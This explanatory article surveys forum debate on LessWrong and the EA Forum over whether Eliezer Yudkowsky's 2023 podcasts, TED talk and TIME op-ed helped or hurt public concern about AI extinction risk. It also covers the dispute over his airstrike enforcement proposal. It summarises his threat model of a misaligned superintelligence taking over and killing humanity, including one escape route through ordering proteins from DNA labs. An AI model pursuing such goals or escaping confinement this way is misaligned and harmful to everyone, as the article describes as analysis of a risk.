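# Did Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 media appearances harm the credibility of AI risk? The dispute on LessWrong and the EA Forum

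## The appearances, the two forums and the question in dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has worked since 2001 on how to build a powerful AI that does not kill everyone. For most of that time, his readers were programmers, philosophers and a few specialists. In 2023, a few months after the chatbot ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI, he reached much larger audiences by going on podcasts, writing for TIME magazine and speaking at the TED conference. Each time, he said that advanced AI would probably kill every human being.

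People argued on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, about whether Yudkowsky's media campaign was wise. Many of those who argued hardest agreed with him that the danger was real. They disagreed about whether he was getting the public to take AI extinction risk seriously or making the idea and everyone who held it look ridiculous. AI extinction risk, "x-risk" in forum shorthand, is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans.

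### Who Yudkowsky is and what he claims

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and, in 2009, LessWrong. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down*, the technology news site Slashdot introduced him as a decision theorist and a founder of the field of AI alignment. Alignment is the attempt to give an AI system goals that its makers would endorse.

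Yudkowsky argued in TIME that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people by anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He said nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings, since its developers adjust huge arrays of numbers without understanding what goes on inside them. He argued that a system that did not care would use the world's matter, including the matter people are made of, for other purposes, and that nobody would be left to learn from the mistake and try again.

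Yudkowsky's argument requires only a system that searches very effectively for ways to reach some outcome, and an outcome that leaves no room for people. The machine need not be conscious or hate anyone. He does not think confining it to a computer would make it safe, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email, and a clever enough program could use them to start building things in the physical world. He gives no date, and says that an AI laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. He grants that people could in principle survive building such a machine with enough preparation, but thinks this could easily take thirty years or more. He therefore wants an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs (the long computations that produce the most capable models). Governments would enforce the ban, in the last resort by bombing a data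 centre that broke it, though he does not expect them to adopt it.

The strength of the claim varied between appearances. In TIME, Yudkowsky limited it to what would happen "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". The blurb for EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023) omitted that condition and said that once AI becomes smarter than people, everyone will die. TED's description of Yudkowsky (2023), *Will superintelligent AI end the world?*, was milder, saying that such an AI "could probably kill us all". A listener could therefore find the EconTalk wording absurd without rejecting the argument in TIME.

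Other people who worry about AI reject the conclusion itself. In July 2023 Yudkowsky joined a roundtable on Coleman Hughes's podcast with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In the transcript on Aaronson's blog, Marcus says that extinction is not particularly likely and that the real worry is mayhem from machines that nobody can make follow instructions.

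### The appearances of 2023

The forum threads concern seven appearances, all within eleven weeks.

- 20 February: Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, released *159 - We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Bankless, 2023), an interview of 1 hour 38 minutes.
- 29 March: TIME published Yudkowsky's article, which answered an open letter of the same day asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause. He added clarifications on Twitter on 30 and 31 March.
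- 30 March: the computer scientist Lex Fridman released a conversation of 3 hours 22 minutes as Lex Fridman Podcast's *#368* (2023).
- 6 April: Dwarkesh Patel, whose show then bore the name The Lunar Society, released the longest of the interviews, at 4 hours 3 minutes, now listed as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023).
- 18 April: Yudkowsky spoke for about six minutes at the TED conference in Vancouver, on a few days' notice.
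- 4 May: Ross Scott, who makes videos about computer games, posted a debate with him on his own site as Accursed Farms' *Discussion / debate with AI expert Eliezer Yudkowsky*.
- 8 May: the economist Russ Roberts released his interview on EconTalk, at 1 hour 18 minutes.

The date of Yudkowsky's TED talk rests on a commenter in the LessWrong thread *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, who found him on the programme for a conference that ran from 17 to 21 April and matched this with a tweet of the 18th. At that point only the people in the hall, and perhaps some paying viewers, had heard him. In early May an account belonging to TEDx, the local events that use TED's name, put the recording on YouTube before TED released it. The LessWrong user bayesed (2023) linked to it in the same thread on 7 May, and the video later went private. TED released the talk on its own podcast on 11 July. Anyone who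 attributes a shift in public opinion to the talk therefore needs to specify which release they think caused it.

Usable audience figures cover only two of the seven appearances. A copy of the YouTube page for Bankless (2023) shows 294,537 views, and a summary page for the Fridman video, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), shows 1.8 million. Both copies are undated, so the final totals may be higher. The counts include people who didn't watch the full three hours and exclude those who listened through a podcast app. They still suggest an audience of hundreds of thousands for Bankless and probably more than a million for Fridman. A few dozen people took part in each thread debating the effect on those audiences.

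### LessWrong, the EA Forum and their votes

LessWrong began as a group blog about clear thinking, and Yudkowsky's essays made up much of its early content. AI alignment has since become one of its main subjects. Anyone may register, but programmers, AI researchers and long-time readers do much of the writing. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs it, and its writers include employees of charities and of the foundations that fund AI safety work. The two sites share software and many users, and writers often post the same text on both. Most regulars on either site had encountered the idea that AI might kill everyone before the Bankless interview, so their own reactions are a poor guide to those of the listeners they were arguing about.

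Readers on both forums vote on posts and comments. Upvotes raise a contribution's karma score and downvotes lower it. "Strong" votes count for more, as do votes from users who have high karma themselves. Karma is meant to show whether a contribution is worth reading. By 2023 both sites had added a separate agreement vote on comments, which readers use to mark whether they think the comment is right. The two scores can differ. For example, a careful defence of an unpopular view can have high karma and negative agreement.

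A comment's points reflect the votes of people who opened the thread and read that far, with long-standing members' votes counting for more. Both camps read these numbers as signals, since a comment that calls an interview a disaster looks weightier with eighty points beside it. But the points don't measure how the interview affected listeners outside the forums.

On LessWrong's *Interviews* page, the post linking to the Bankless interview has 83 points and 54 comments, and the post linking to the Fridman interview has 38 points and 33 comments. The Fridman interview had about six times as many YouTube views, but its post got less than half the karma, perhaps only because Bankless came first. Such karma reflects what regular users found interesting that week. The same page lists a 2021 post with 117 points whose author could not get an interview with Yudkowsky and simulated one.

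### Persuasion, standing and policy

Whether Yudkowsky helped or hurt is at least three questions, which can have different answers, but the threads mostly treated them as one.

One question is whether people who heard Yudkowsky came away more or less inclined to believe that AI might kill everyone. The natural measure is the change in a listener's p(doom), the forum writers' term for a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

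The effect on the standing of other people who warn about AI is a separate question. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in twenty, and who wants safety tests rather than a ban, may get a warmer hearing because Yudkowsky has made her look moderate. Or officials may now associate her with the man who wrote about airstrikes. Either could happen whatever his own listeners concluded, since officials could be influenced by his reputation without ever having heard him speak.

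Policy is a separate matter, and includes laws, treaties, budgets and the rules that AI companies set for themselves. A speaker can persuade a million people without changing any regulation, or persuade almost nobody in the general audience and still change policy a great deal if one of those persuaded is drafting a bill.

Commenters often moved between persuasion, standing and policy without saying so. In the LessWrong thread on the TED talk, one admirer of Yudkowsky began with listeners who are put off by his manner and go looking for counterarguments. The same comment called the prospect of him as "the public face of the movement" devastating, then turned to humanity's odds of survival. The only evidence it offered was the hostile reactions the writer had personally come across. Optimists could do the same. On the EA Forum, in the thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to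 Shut it All Down*, a commenter reported that the TIME article had come up at a White House press briefing. That is evidence of attention, but showing an effect on policy would require evidence that an official then did something they would not otherwise have done.

### Four concepts for weighing the evidence

What the two camps disagreed about, when they were being careful, was the net effect of an appearance: the people and institutions it moved toward taking the risk seriously, minus those it moved away, compared with what would have happened without it. If *T* is the number who moved toward and *A* the number who moved away, then

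net effect = (*T* − *A*) with the appearance − (*T* − *A*) without it.

Suppose that in the month after an interview, 1,500 of its listeners grow more worried about AI and 400 grow less worried, but 900 of the first group and 100 of the second would have changed their minds anyway because of the news. The interview then made 600 people more worried and 300 less worried, a net effect of 300. Commenters could honestly call it a triumph or a disaster, depending on which group they had met. This calculation counts every listener equally, which suits the question of persuasion better than the question of policy, where one legislator may matter more than several thousand podcast subscribers.

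The second bracket in the formula is what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Had Yudkowsky turned Bankless down, the hosts might have booked a calmer AI researcher or gone back to cryptocurrency. His interview could look harmful compared with the first alternative and useful compared with the second. Much of the forum dispute depends on this choice of comparison. People who wanted a more polished speaker were comparing him with an ideal guest, while his defenders tended to compare his appearances with no coverage of AI risk at all.

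The TIME article appeared on the same day as the open letter, which according to Slashdot already had more than 1,100 signatures, and two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Any effect of the article on public worry is therefore confounded, since a rise that April could have come from any of the three. The three effects are harder to separate than usual because Yudkowsky wrote the article in reply to the letter, and the letter used GPT-4 as the benchmark for which systems to pause.

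A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people who comment, vote or report back differ from the whole audience. Under Scott's post on Accursed Farms, one viewer wrote that he had given up after an hour because the talk was going in circles, but most people who switch off a long video never register on a forum to say so. Other reactions can be overrepresented. Someone who first read about AI because an interview frightened him might well end up on LessWrong and say what had brought him there, while someone who laughed and closed the tab would not.

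## Bankless and the other long podcasts: could newcomers follow him?

Most of Yudkowsky's listeners left no record of what they thought, but the hosts of Bankless, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, recorded and published their reactions.

### The Bankless hosts

Adams and Hoffman had planned an AI episode for cryptocurrency investors that would start with ChatGPT. In an introduction they recorded soon after the interview, Adams told listeners to stop there unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He said he felt shaken and wanted to refute Yudkowsky but did not know enough to. He compared himself to a patient who appreciates a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness. Hoffman said they had dropped their agenda partway through because nothing else on it seemed to matter, though he described himself as someone who shrugs such things off and gets on with his life. The hosts' conversation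 afterwards, Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), would normally have gone only to paying subscribers, but they released it to everyone the next day.

Yudkowsky came back for a live question session on Twitter. Hoffman told him that raising more objections would feel like bargaining with death. Another participant, 0xLucas, spoke of "my own mini existential crisis", according to a list of corrections under the LessWrong post *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*.

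Forum readers had reason to take this as a conversion. Both hosts, who usually talk about money, were frightened after listening to the argument for an hour and a half, and Adams ended the episode by sending his audience to MIRI's website. But he was not quite a newcomer. He told Yudkowsky that he had read a lot of his writing and had heard him on earlier podcasts, including Sam Harris's in 2018. Some people in cryptocurrency had already given MIRI money, among them Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum. Neither host gave a p(doom) before or after. A host's fear can also help advertise an episode, and Bankless used the existential crisis to promote this one in its listing. Nothing suggests that Adams was acting, but he had no reason to play his reaction down.

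The transcript has some evidence of how well the hosts followed Yudkowsky's argument, apart from how much it frightened them. He explained superintelligence by analogy with stock prices. He first checked that the hosts knew the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know, and Adams assured him that they did. Yudkowsky then said that an ordinary investor cannot reliably predict next week's price of Microsoft shares better than the market does, and that a superintelligence would have that sort of advantage over all of humanity in everything. Adams summed this up as a machine that knows all our moves in advance. He had the gist but overstated it, and Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the machine would have good guesses about our moves and good replies to them.

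Listeners' questions in the follow-up session also suggest that they had followed his argument. One asked how an AI could manipulate matter without someone to act for it physically, and another asked why it would not leave Earth and ignore us. Adams also reported that some listeners had dismissed the interview as "Doomerism", the latest in a series of false alarms that included nuclear war. The interview made some people more worried and left others scornful, but nobody counted how many reacted each way.

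When Adams asked what he hoped people would take away from the interview, Yudkowsky said it would most likely do more harm than good. He was thinking of the many listeners he expected to come up with clever solutions of a kind he had been arguing against since 2003, not of his reputation. He described going on the show as an experiment, and he doubted that spreading awareness would achieve much, since he did not know what the people who understood him could then do.

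Adams also asked whom else the show should talk to. Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as the person with a coherent technical view opposed to his own, but expected him to find it harder to explain himself in concrete terms. For clearer explanations he suggested Ajeya Cotra, who had worked with Christiano, and the journalist Kelsey Piper. The calmer guest that critics wanted was therefore possible. However, Adams said in the follow-up session that Bankless would do more episodes on AI. If Yudkowsky's alarm made the hosts want to hear from calmer guests, treating him as having taken their place understates what he did for the subject.

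### The LessWrong thread and Quintin Pope's rebuttal

The LessWrong post with the interview transcript drew 89 comments. Many were about whether Yudkowsky was right, including a very long exchange between two users over how soon a self-improving AI would run into limits. Only a few were about whether outsiders could follow him.

One commenter saw a failure of communication between cultures. AI researchers outside the alignment field could be won over, the commenter thought, but Yudkowsky went off on "nerdy/rationalist-y" tangents instead of leading them from their view to his. ("Rationalist" is what many LessWrong readers call themselves.) Someone replied that Christiano and others had already spent several hundred hours, on one participant's rough estimate, trying to close the gap between their views and Yudkowsky's, and that it hadn't really worked. This counts against the idea that he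 needs only a clearer presentation, since Christiano knew the vocabulary and had far more time than a podcast allows, and he still disagreed.

Another user, Paradiddle, objected to Yudkowsky's suggestion that Christiano was the one opponent with a coherent technical view. Yudkowsky had mispronounced the name of François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, and Paradiddle took this as a sign that Yudkowsky did not engage seriously with people who disagreed with him. Paradiddle partly withdrew the charge when somebody pointed out that Yudkowsky had published an essay answering Chollet in 2017. Few newcomers would have noticed the mispronunciation, but small signs of carelessness may matter more to his standing with experts.

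The episode also drew a response from an expert critic, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%. He had noticed that people who rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion tended not to engage with his specific arguments, so he answered the podcast claim by claim. Seven months earlier he had published a criticism of one of Yudkowsky's written arguments, which by his own estimate had drawn less than 5% of the comments that the podcast rebuttal got in a day. Yudkowsky's publicity had thus brought his critic more readers too. That counts against the appearance if the aim was to raise listeners' p(doom), since EA Forum readers with no technical training praised the rebuttal for its clarity. But the rebuttal also suggests that experts took the risk seriously, because researchers do not usually write long, careful answers to cranks, and even Pope's 5% would alarm most people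 who had never thought about the question. On balance I think the rebuttal counts slightly in the appearance's favour, but only slightly because it was posted on the forums, where few Bankless listeners are likely to have seen it.

Yudkowsky's reply probably lost him more goodwill than the rebuttal did. He wrote that the post was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point, then said he was surprised that anyone would answer an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience rather than his more careful written arguments. One commenter, who had donated to MIRI, called this "insanely disappointing". Others defended him, saying he had already debated capable critics at length. A third view was that Pope was addressing the podcast's listeners, who could hardly be expected to find the written version when the podcast had not mentioned it.

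Pope did name a strongest point, and Yudkowsky answered that Pope had completely misunderstood what he was trying to say on Bankless. Pope accepted the correction about Yudkowsky's meaning, added it to his post, and explained there why he still disagreed. Since a specialist who had read much of Yudkowsky's work misunderstood one of his spoken remarks, listeners without that background presumably misunderstood more of them.

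### The Lunar Society, EconTalk and Accursed Farms

In April, a LessWrong commenter on the Lunar Society episode was glad to see Yudkowsky on "a real media blitz tour". Another was extremely happy with the interview but said it added to a major concern about how he was conducting the publicity campaign. A third wished he had spent the time on a proper paper, with definitions and references, that critics could cite and attack.

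The person who posted the interview on the EA Forum called it the most accessible in-depth introduction to Yudkowsky's thinking so far, and said they had learned his views more efficiently from it than from his essays. They also thought he "could still benefit from some help with PR", since the public and policymakers have different norms and frames of reference from his usual readers. They proposed a podcast about AI safety with a charismatic host who already had a following.

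These views came from people who had already read Yudkowsky, and the interview suited them. Patel brought up "orthogonality" (the idea that a mind can be very intelligent and have almost any goal) and "the shoggoth" (a nickname for whatever lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner) without defining them. In his announcement, he advised anyone who wanted the crux of the conversation to skip to 2 hours 35 minutes. Even on LessWrong, one reader had to ask what Yudkowsky meant when he suggested enhancing human intelligence as a possible way out.

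The harshest review of Yudkowsky's EconTalk interview came from a listener who was already mostly convinced by him. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a thread on the discussion site The Motte, the listener called the conversation a "train wreck". By this account, Roberts opened with an easy question about why AI would kill everyone, Yudkowsky asked him to explain why it wouldn't so that he could pick the answer apart, and the pattern then repeated. The listener thought Yudkowsky should have used Roberts to reach a large audience instead of trying to demolish Roberts's reasoning.

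The listener advised Yudkowsky to prepare a five-minute case without jargon. He should practise it, the listener said, on people who knew no mathematics or programming and had never read the Sequences, his long series of essays on LessWrong. The listener thought the Patel interview was much better, mostly because Patel knew more and asked better questions.

Others on The Motte disagreed about whom to blame. One said that Roberts's interviews were always underwhelming and that he lacked the scientific background to argue back. Another thought that Yudkowsky was only after donations. A devoted EconTalk listener had skipped the episode because he was tired of AI doom, which had already "fully failed to convince" him. The original reviewer was sure that Yudkowsky had come across as a crank to anyone new to him, but this was a guess, and nobody in the replies reported having that reaction as a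 newcomer.

Yudkowsky's debate with Ross Scott of Accursed Farms, four days before EconTalk, had gone wrong in a similar way. The LessWrong user who opened a thread on it felt that it "didn't go so well" and suggested that people with better things to do might skip it. Yudkowsky spent most of the two-plus hours questioning Scott to find out why he felt that AI was not really intelligent and therefore not dangerous. One commenter wanted Yudkowsky to be more polite and stop interrupting, but liked how he summed up Scott's position at the end. Another found Scott so rambling that they could only manage an hour, and thought Yudkowsky was more patient than they would have been. That commenter had hoped Scott would begin by asking why Yudkowsky was so sure that AI would kill everyone, though Roberts began that way on EconTalk and it didn't help.

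The person who opened the thread was more charitable, suggesting that Yudkowsky seemed to have gone on the show to learn how to talk to a different audience. If so, a poor performance in front of Scott's viewers might eventually have been worthwhile because of what he learned. Judging that would require following his interviews over a longer period.

### Does he talk "oddly"?

Some complaints were about his manner more than his arguments. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter said Yudkowsky was good at sounding "intensely spooky" but poor at explaining how the danger would work, and added, "Notice how oddly he talks". Someone who had watched him several times, including on Bankless, replied that he had never seemed odd and asked for an example. The answer was that he talked like a rationalist: "I do it too, so do you." The second commenter was still unconvinced, saying that Yudkowsky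 was unusually articulate but did not sound different in kind from the Bankless hosts or Lex Fridman.

Neither commenter cited an outsider's opinion. If the first was right, LessWrong readers would struggle to notice what is strange about Yudkowsky because they share it. The second could fairly reply that advice shouldn't be based on a quality nobody can describe.

### Ezra Klein's interview, October 2025

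People made the same complaints two and a half years later, when Yudkowsky appeared on the podcast of *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein. By then Yudkowsky had a book to discuss and much more practice. Klein's audience is interested in politics and is probably closer to policymakers than Bankless's was.

One LessWrong commenter spent most of the episode "tearing my hair out in frustration". Yudkowsky seemed to this listener to offer analogies with no obvious connection to Klein's questions instead of answering them. The commenter's friend, a fan of Klein, had said unprompted that he could not understand what Yudkowsky was saying. Others had looked at the YouTube comments. Viewers there wrote, in some of the most upvoted comments, that he was not the best communicator, and people complained that he was confusing, too technical and too fond of metaphor.

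One of his examples may have made him seem cold, even to listeners who followed his reasoning. He mentioned a chatbot that had encouraged a boy to kill himself, to make the point that no one had programmed it to do so. A YouTube commenter told him that the boy had died. A LessWrong user remarked that most people telling the story would have mentioned the death, and would not have treated the case solely as evidence for an abstract point.

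Another poster on the same site thought it "pretty much the ideal Yudkowsky interview" for people outside the rationalist world. The poster thought Klein was sceptical but sympathetic, knew Yudkowsky's strengths and weaknesses, and kept the conversation from getting stuck. The poster planned to send the episode to sceptical acquaintances and thought it might make a real difference. One commenter replied by pointing to the YouTube complaints, but admitted they didn't know of a much better interview to recommend. Another reported that "my girlfriend's boss" had no set opinion beforehand and found the episode convincing.

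The accounts of the boss and the friend who got lost are better evidence than most of the comments guessing how Yudkowsky sounded to outsiders, because they describe how two outsiders actually reacted. But the two reactions were opposite, and both were relayed to the forum by people with opinions of their own. The YouTube comments come from a wider public, but they may be subject to the same selection effect as the forum threads.

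### Four explanations for the mixed results

The best-supported explanation is that Yudkowsky assumes knowledge his listeners do not have. LessWrong readers call this gap "inferential distance", meaning the number of steps a listener needs before a conclusion makes sense. A commenter on the Klein interview gave Yudkowsky's use of evolution as an example. Evolution shaped humans to have children, yet it produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky often uses this to argue that a training process can produce a mind that wants something other than what the process selected for. The commenter found the argument persuasive because evolution had long been central to how he saw the world, but he thought most people had learned about it once and did not use it in their thinking.

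This also explains why the stock-price comparison went over well on Bankless. The hosts already believed that markets are hard to beat, so Yudkowsky had to teach them only one new thing. The complaint that he relies too much on analogies is therefore too broad. On the Lunar Society, when Patel suggested that a model trained on human writing might end up with something like a human psychology, Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer does not become Buffy. Patel saw the point at once and offered a rival comparison, a child whose parents bring it up to be nice. Yudkowsky's analogies seem to have failed when listeners did not know the thing he was comparing AI to, or could not tell which question he was answering.

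The host also made a difference, though perhaps the host's skill mattered less than who ended up asking the questions. Adams and Hoffman knew little about alignment, yet their interview worked better than the one with Roberts, an experienced interviewer. On Bankless and the Lunar Society, Yudkowsky answered the hosts' questions and objections. On EconTalk and Accursed Farms, he spent much of the time examining the host's reasons, so people who had come to hear his argument heard him criticise the host's instead. That was his choice at least as much as the hosts'. Klein, whom even Yudkowsky's critics thought sensible, did ask the questions, but some listeners still couldn't follow.

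Interview length explains less about whether newcomers could follow Yudkowsky than supporters of that explanation think. One commenter argued that he does best in long interviews, where he has time to learn what the host believes and adapt his examples, and that Klein's format was too short. But the Bankless interview was only twenty minutes longer than the one on EconTalk, and the Accursed Farms debate was longer than either. Also, the listeners who finish a four-hour interview and praise it probably needed the least help following it.

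Timing may partly explain why the EconTalk interview went down less well than the Bankless one. In February the argument was new to many podcast listeners. By May they had seen the release of GPT-4, the open letter and weeks of news coverage, and at least one EconTalk regular was sick of the subject.

A clearer speaker would not necessarily have been more convincing. Christiano understood Yudkowsky's argument about as well as anyone and rejected much of it. Adams was frightened by an argument he said he did not know enough to dispute.

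## The TIME article: did calling for a shutdown enforced by airstrikes alienate readers?

Critics of the podcasts mostly complained about how Yudkowsky explained himself. After the TIME article of 29 March, they complained about what he wanted governments to do, especially a clause on airstrikes. Even some sympathetic readers wished he had left that clause out.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky said the six-month pause proposed in the open letter was better than none, but he didn't sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. A reader copied his own list of measures to the EA Forum under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. It begins with an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. He might allow an exception for AI trained only on biology problems and not on internet text,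 but he would drop even that if it complicated matters.

Governments would also close the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. They would track every GPU sold, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient.

Two further passages caused most of the controversy. In the first, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he wrote that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange if that were necessary to reduce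 the risk of large training runs.

On the Lunar Society podcast, recorded the day after the article came out, Patel asked what the point of it was, since governments would probably not agree to its proposals. Yudkowsky said he had thought so too, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry saw things differently. He had written in TIME that when such people first heard of the extinction risk, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build the technology. He thought they deserved to hear what stopping it would take. They were the readers he most wanted to reach, but most of the surviving reactions came from AI researchers and forum regulars.

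### Treaty enforcement, or war on countries that never signed?

In the LessWrong thread, also called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter said the airstrike sentence was likely to inflame people but insisted that it was not a call for violence. The commenter argued that treaties with clear limits and known penalties make shooting wars less likely. Another replied, "It is absolutely a call for violence," and pointed to the words "outside the agreement". This critic argued that a country that signs a treaty and cheats has broken a promise, but that bombing a country that never signed means imposing your will on it.

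A third person asked whether proposing any law that carries the death penalty would then count as a call for violence, and the critic said yes. Another user compared the article to calls for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which supporters had also described as self-defence. A defender replied that the phrase "calls for violence" would make people imagine one country bombing data centres on its own, when Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to treat AI as the world treats nuclear and biological weapons.

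By this stage the two sides were arguing partly about a phrase. Both accepted that states would, as a last resort, bomb a building that might have people in it. They disagreed more seriously about whether that would be normal.

Defenders on the EA Forum cited the Biological Weapons Convention, suggesting that a country that refused to join it and then openly built such weapons would expect some response from the members, possibly a military one. They added that diplomacy and sanctions would come before any strike, and that smaller countries would probably give in. One commenter recalled that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and that neither raid had led to war. The user Jason replied that both times a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. On LessWrong,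 a critic wrote that states had rarely used force over breaches of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the legality was doubtful when they did, and that nobody had seriously proposed risking a nuclear exchange to stop a violation.

These precedents would cover a strike on a weak country but offer little support for one on China or Russia, where several commenters expected the important clusters to be. Yudkowsky did not say which kind of country he meant. Greg_Colbourn, another EA Forum user, took "rogue" to mean a reckless private group or a terrorist cell. Jason answered that any such group would operate on some country's territory, and that the talk of nuclear war would make little sense if terrorists were the target.

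A LessWrong reader pictured all the great powers agreeing first, perhaps through the UN Security Council, and then enforcing the ban on everyone else. Someone pointed out that enforcement would then carry no risk of a nuclear exchange, which seems right and counts against the mildest interpretation of the article. "Treaty enforcement" fairly describes the world Yudkowsky hoped for, but the critics were correct that he would also have used force against countries that had not joined.

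Yudkowsky did not propose nuclear strikes. One of his defenders on the EA Forum had assumed that he might accept them against a hardened data centre, but withdrew the claim after Yudkowsky explained that he had no such response in mind. But a conventional raid on a nuclear power could still start a nuclear war, which was the main worry of the people who called the plan nuclear brinkmanship.

The most careful criticism came from a commenter who was fairly comfortable with the article but asked who would have the authority to order a strike. People know how a bill becomes law within a country, but nobody has settled how many countries must sign a treaty, or how much of the world's population they must represent, before they may threaten the rest. The commenter asked whether NATO could threaten China if it adopted the treaty, and whether both could threaten Russia if China then joined. Yudkowsky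 needed an answer because he draws a sharp line between lawful force and violence by individuals acting on their own, but he didn't give one in TIME. The commenter added that nearly everyone is confused about this, including the critics.

Different estimates of the danger also divided readers. One EA Forum critic thought the proposals appropriate for a person who put extinction near 100%, a belief the critic called absurd. Others replied that 10 or 20% would be enough. A p(doom) cannot settle the matter alone, because the policy would not remove the whole risk and would add one of its own. Suppose it lowers the probability of extinction by *a* and raises the probability of nuclear war by *n*, and that extinction would kill *k* times as many people as nuclear war. Counting only people now alive, the policy saves lives on average if

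*k* × *a* > *n*.

If a nuclear war would kill a quarter of humanity, then *k* is 4, and a treaty that cut the extinction risk by two percentage points could justify up to eight points of extra nuclear risk. One commenter asked a defender of the plan for roughly these two estimates, namely how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre and how much of the AI risk the strategy would remove. Most people in the argument didn't give either estimate.

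One LessWrong user also objected because of timing. They put the risk of extinction this century above 10%, but the risk from any single system trained in the next five years below 1%, and gave this as a reason for speaking so harshly about the plan. Such a reader could understand Yudkowsky perfectly and still be horrified, so better drafting would have won over only some of his critics.

### Who was put off

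One EA Forum commenter reposted a worry from their LessWrong shortform, a page where users post rough notes. They did not expect the proposal to work, and they expected it to make AI safety less credible to people who sympathised with alignment research but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. "In the end, I expect this will just alienate people," they wrote. They were less convinced of doom than Yudkowsky and less cynical about the leading AI companies, and they suggested speeding up alignment research instead of asking for long bans.

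Other people feared guilt by association. The critic who thought the plan made sense only near certainty predicted it would get everyone else "labelled luddites and fearmongerers", particularly if decades passed without a catastrophe. Another commenter predicted terrorist attacks on GPU clusters or AI workers, which would discredit AI safety and perhaps effective altruism too. A third asked sarcastically when the movement's leaders would condemn Yudkowsky for advocating "state-sponsored terrorism in a national magazine".

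All these are predictions about how other people would react. A few comments describe reactions that had already happened, and the most hostile came from inside the AI industry. A LessWrong user reported that the prevailing response they had seen at a leading AI laboratory was that Yudkowsky "came off as an unhinged lunatic". The user thought people there had fixed on the bombs and missed the real disagreement, which was about p(doom). This account is second-hand, and the user didn't name the laboratory or say how many people reacted this way. But the user also said that bombing might follow logically from Yudkowsky's premises, which makes it less likely that they reported the insult to score a point.

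A commenter in the EA Forum thread who works on AI took Yudkowsky to mean that developers believe they are about to kill everyone but keep going because each fears the others won't stop. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be," the developer wrote, explaining that people in the field expect AI to do great good. RobBensinger, defending the article, replied that he knew plenty of researchers who thought AI was likely to kill everyone and worked on it anyway. The developer did not believe him. Another user, Linch, hadn't met anyone working on advanced AI with a p(doom) above 50%, but often talked to people at companies such as OpenAI or DeepMind who put it between 0.1% and 10%. Yudkowsky had clearly alienated the developer, but cutting the mention of airstrikes would not have helped, because the complaint was about his accusation against people who work on AI.

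Some people on Yudkowsky's own side had objections that the same cut would not have addressed. In the LessWrong thread, a user working full-time on AI extinction risk complained that he had written "everyone will die" near the end without expressing any uncertainty. The user also disliked a passage about the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she would not grow up, which Yudkowsky had called "the insider conversation". The critic thought a typical reader would assume researchers usually felt this way, when the passage came from the partner of one man with extreme views.

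Offending people in AI companies matters more under some strategies than others. An EA Forum commenter distinguished between working on alignment while staying friendly with the companies and getting governments to slow AI down even if the companies were furious. The "unhinged lunatic" report describes serious damage to the first strategy, but supporters of the second could dismiss it because companies would have to obey the law whatever they thought of Yudkowsky. The commenter leaned towards regulation but warned that people might stop listening to alarms if nothing bad happened for a few years.

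### Tweets, relatives and Jeff Bezos

A reply to the shortform comment gave several reasons to doubt that the article would alienate readers. Reactions on Twitter seemed fine so far, and the writer's friends and relatives outside effective altruism had grown noticeably more worried about AI over the previous few months. The open letter had also attracted some unexpected signatories, including a prominent person the writer had heard openly criticise effective altruism. The writer expected that a sensible TIME reader who had tried ChatGPT would see the danger in a powerful, quickly advancing technology that nobody understood and that had few rules.

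The relatives are evidence of a receptive audience, but their worry had grown over months and the article was only a day or two old, so Yudkowsky could hardly have caused it. The same goes for the signatories, who had signed a different text.

Someone answered the claim about Twitter with links to 19 critical tweets from 16 accounts. The defender replied that they had searched Twitter for the article's address, sorted the results by date, and still thought the critics were a minority. Searching was the better method, because a list of hostile tweets proves only that they exist, while the newest results don't depend on whom the searcher follows. But the defender gave no counts, and the search would have missed anyone who mocked the article from a screenshot or by quoting another person's tweet. One of the 19 tweets had attracted many quotations of that kind. The balance on Twitter was probably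 worse for Yudkowsky than the search suggested, though nobody in the thread measured it.

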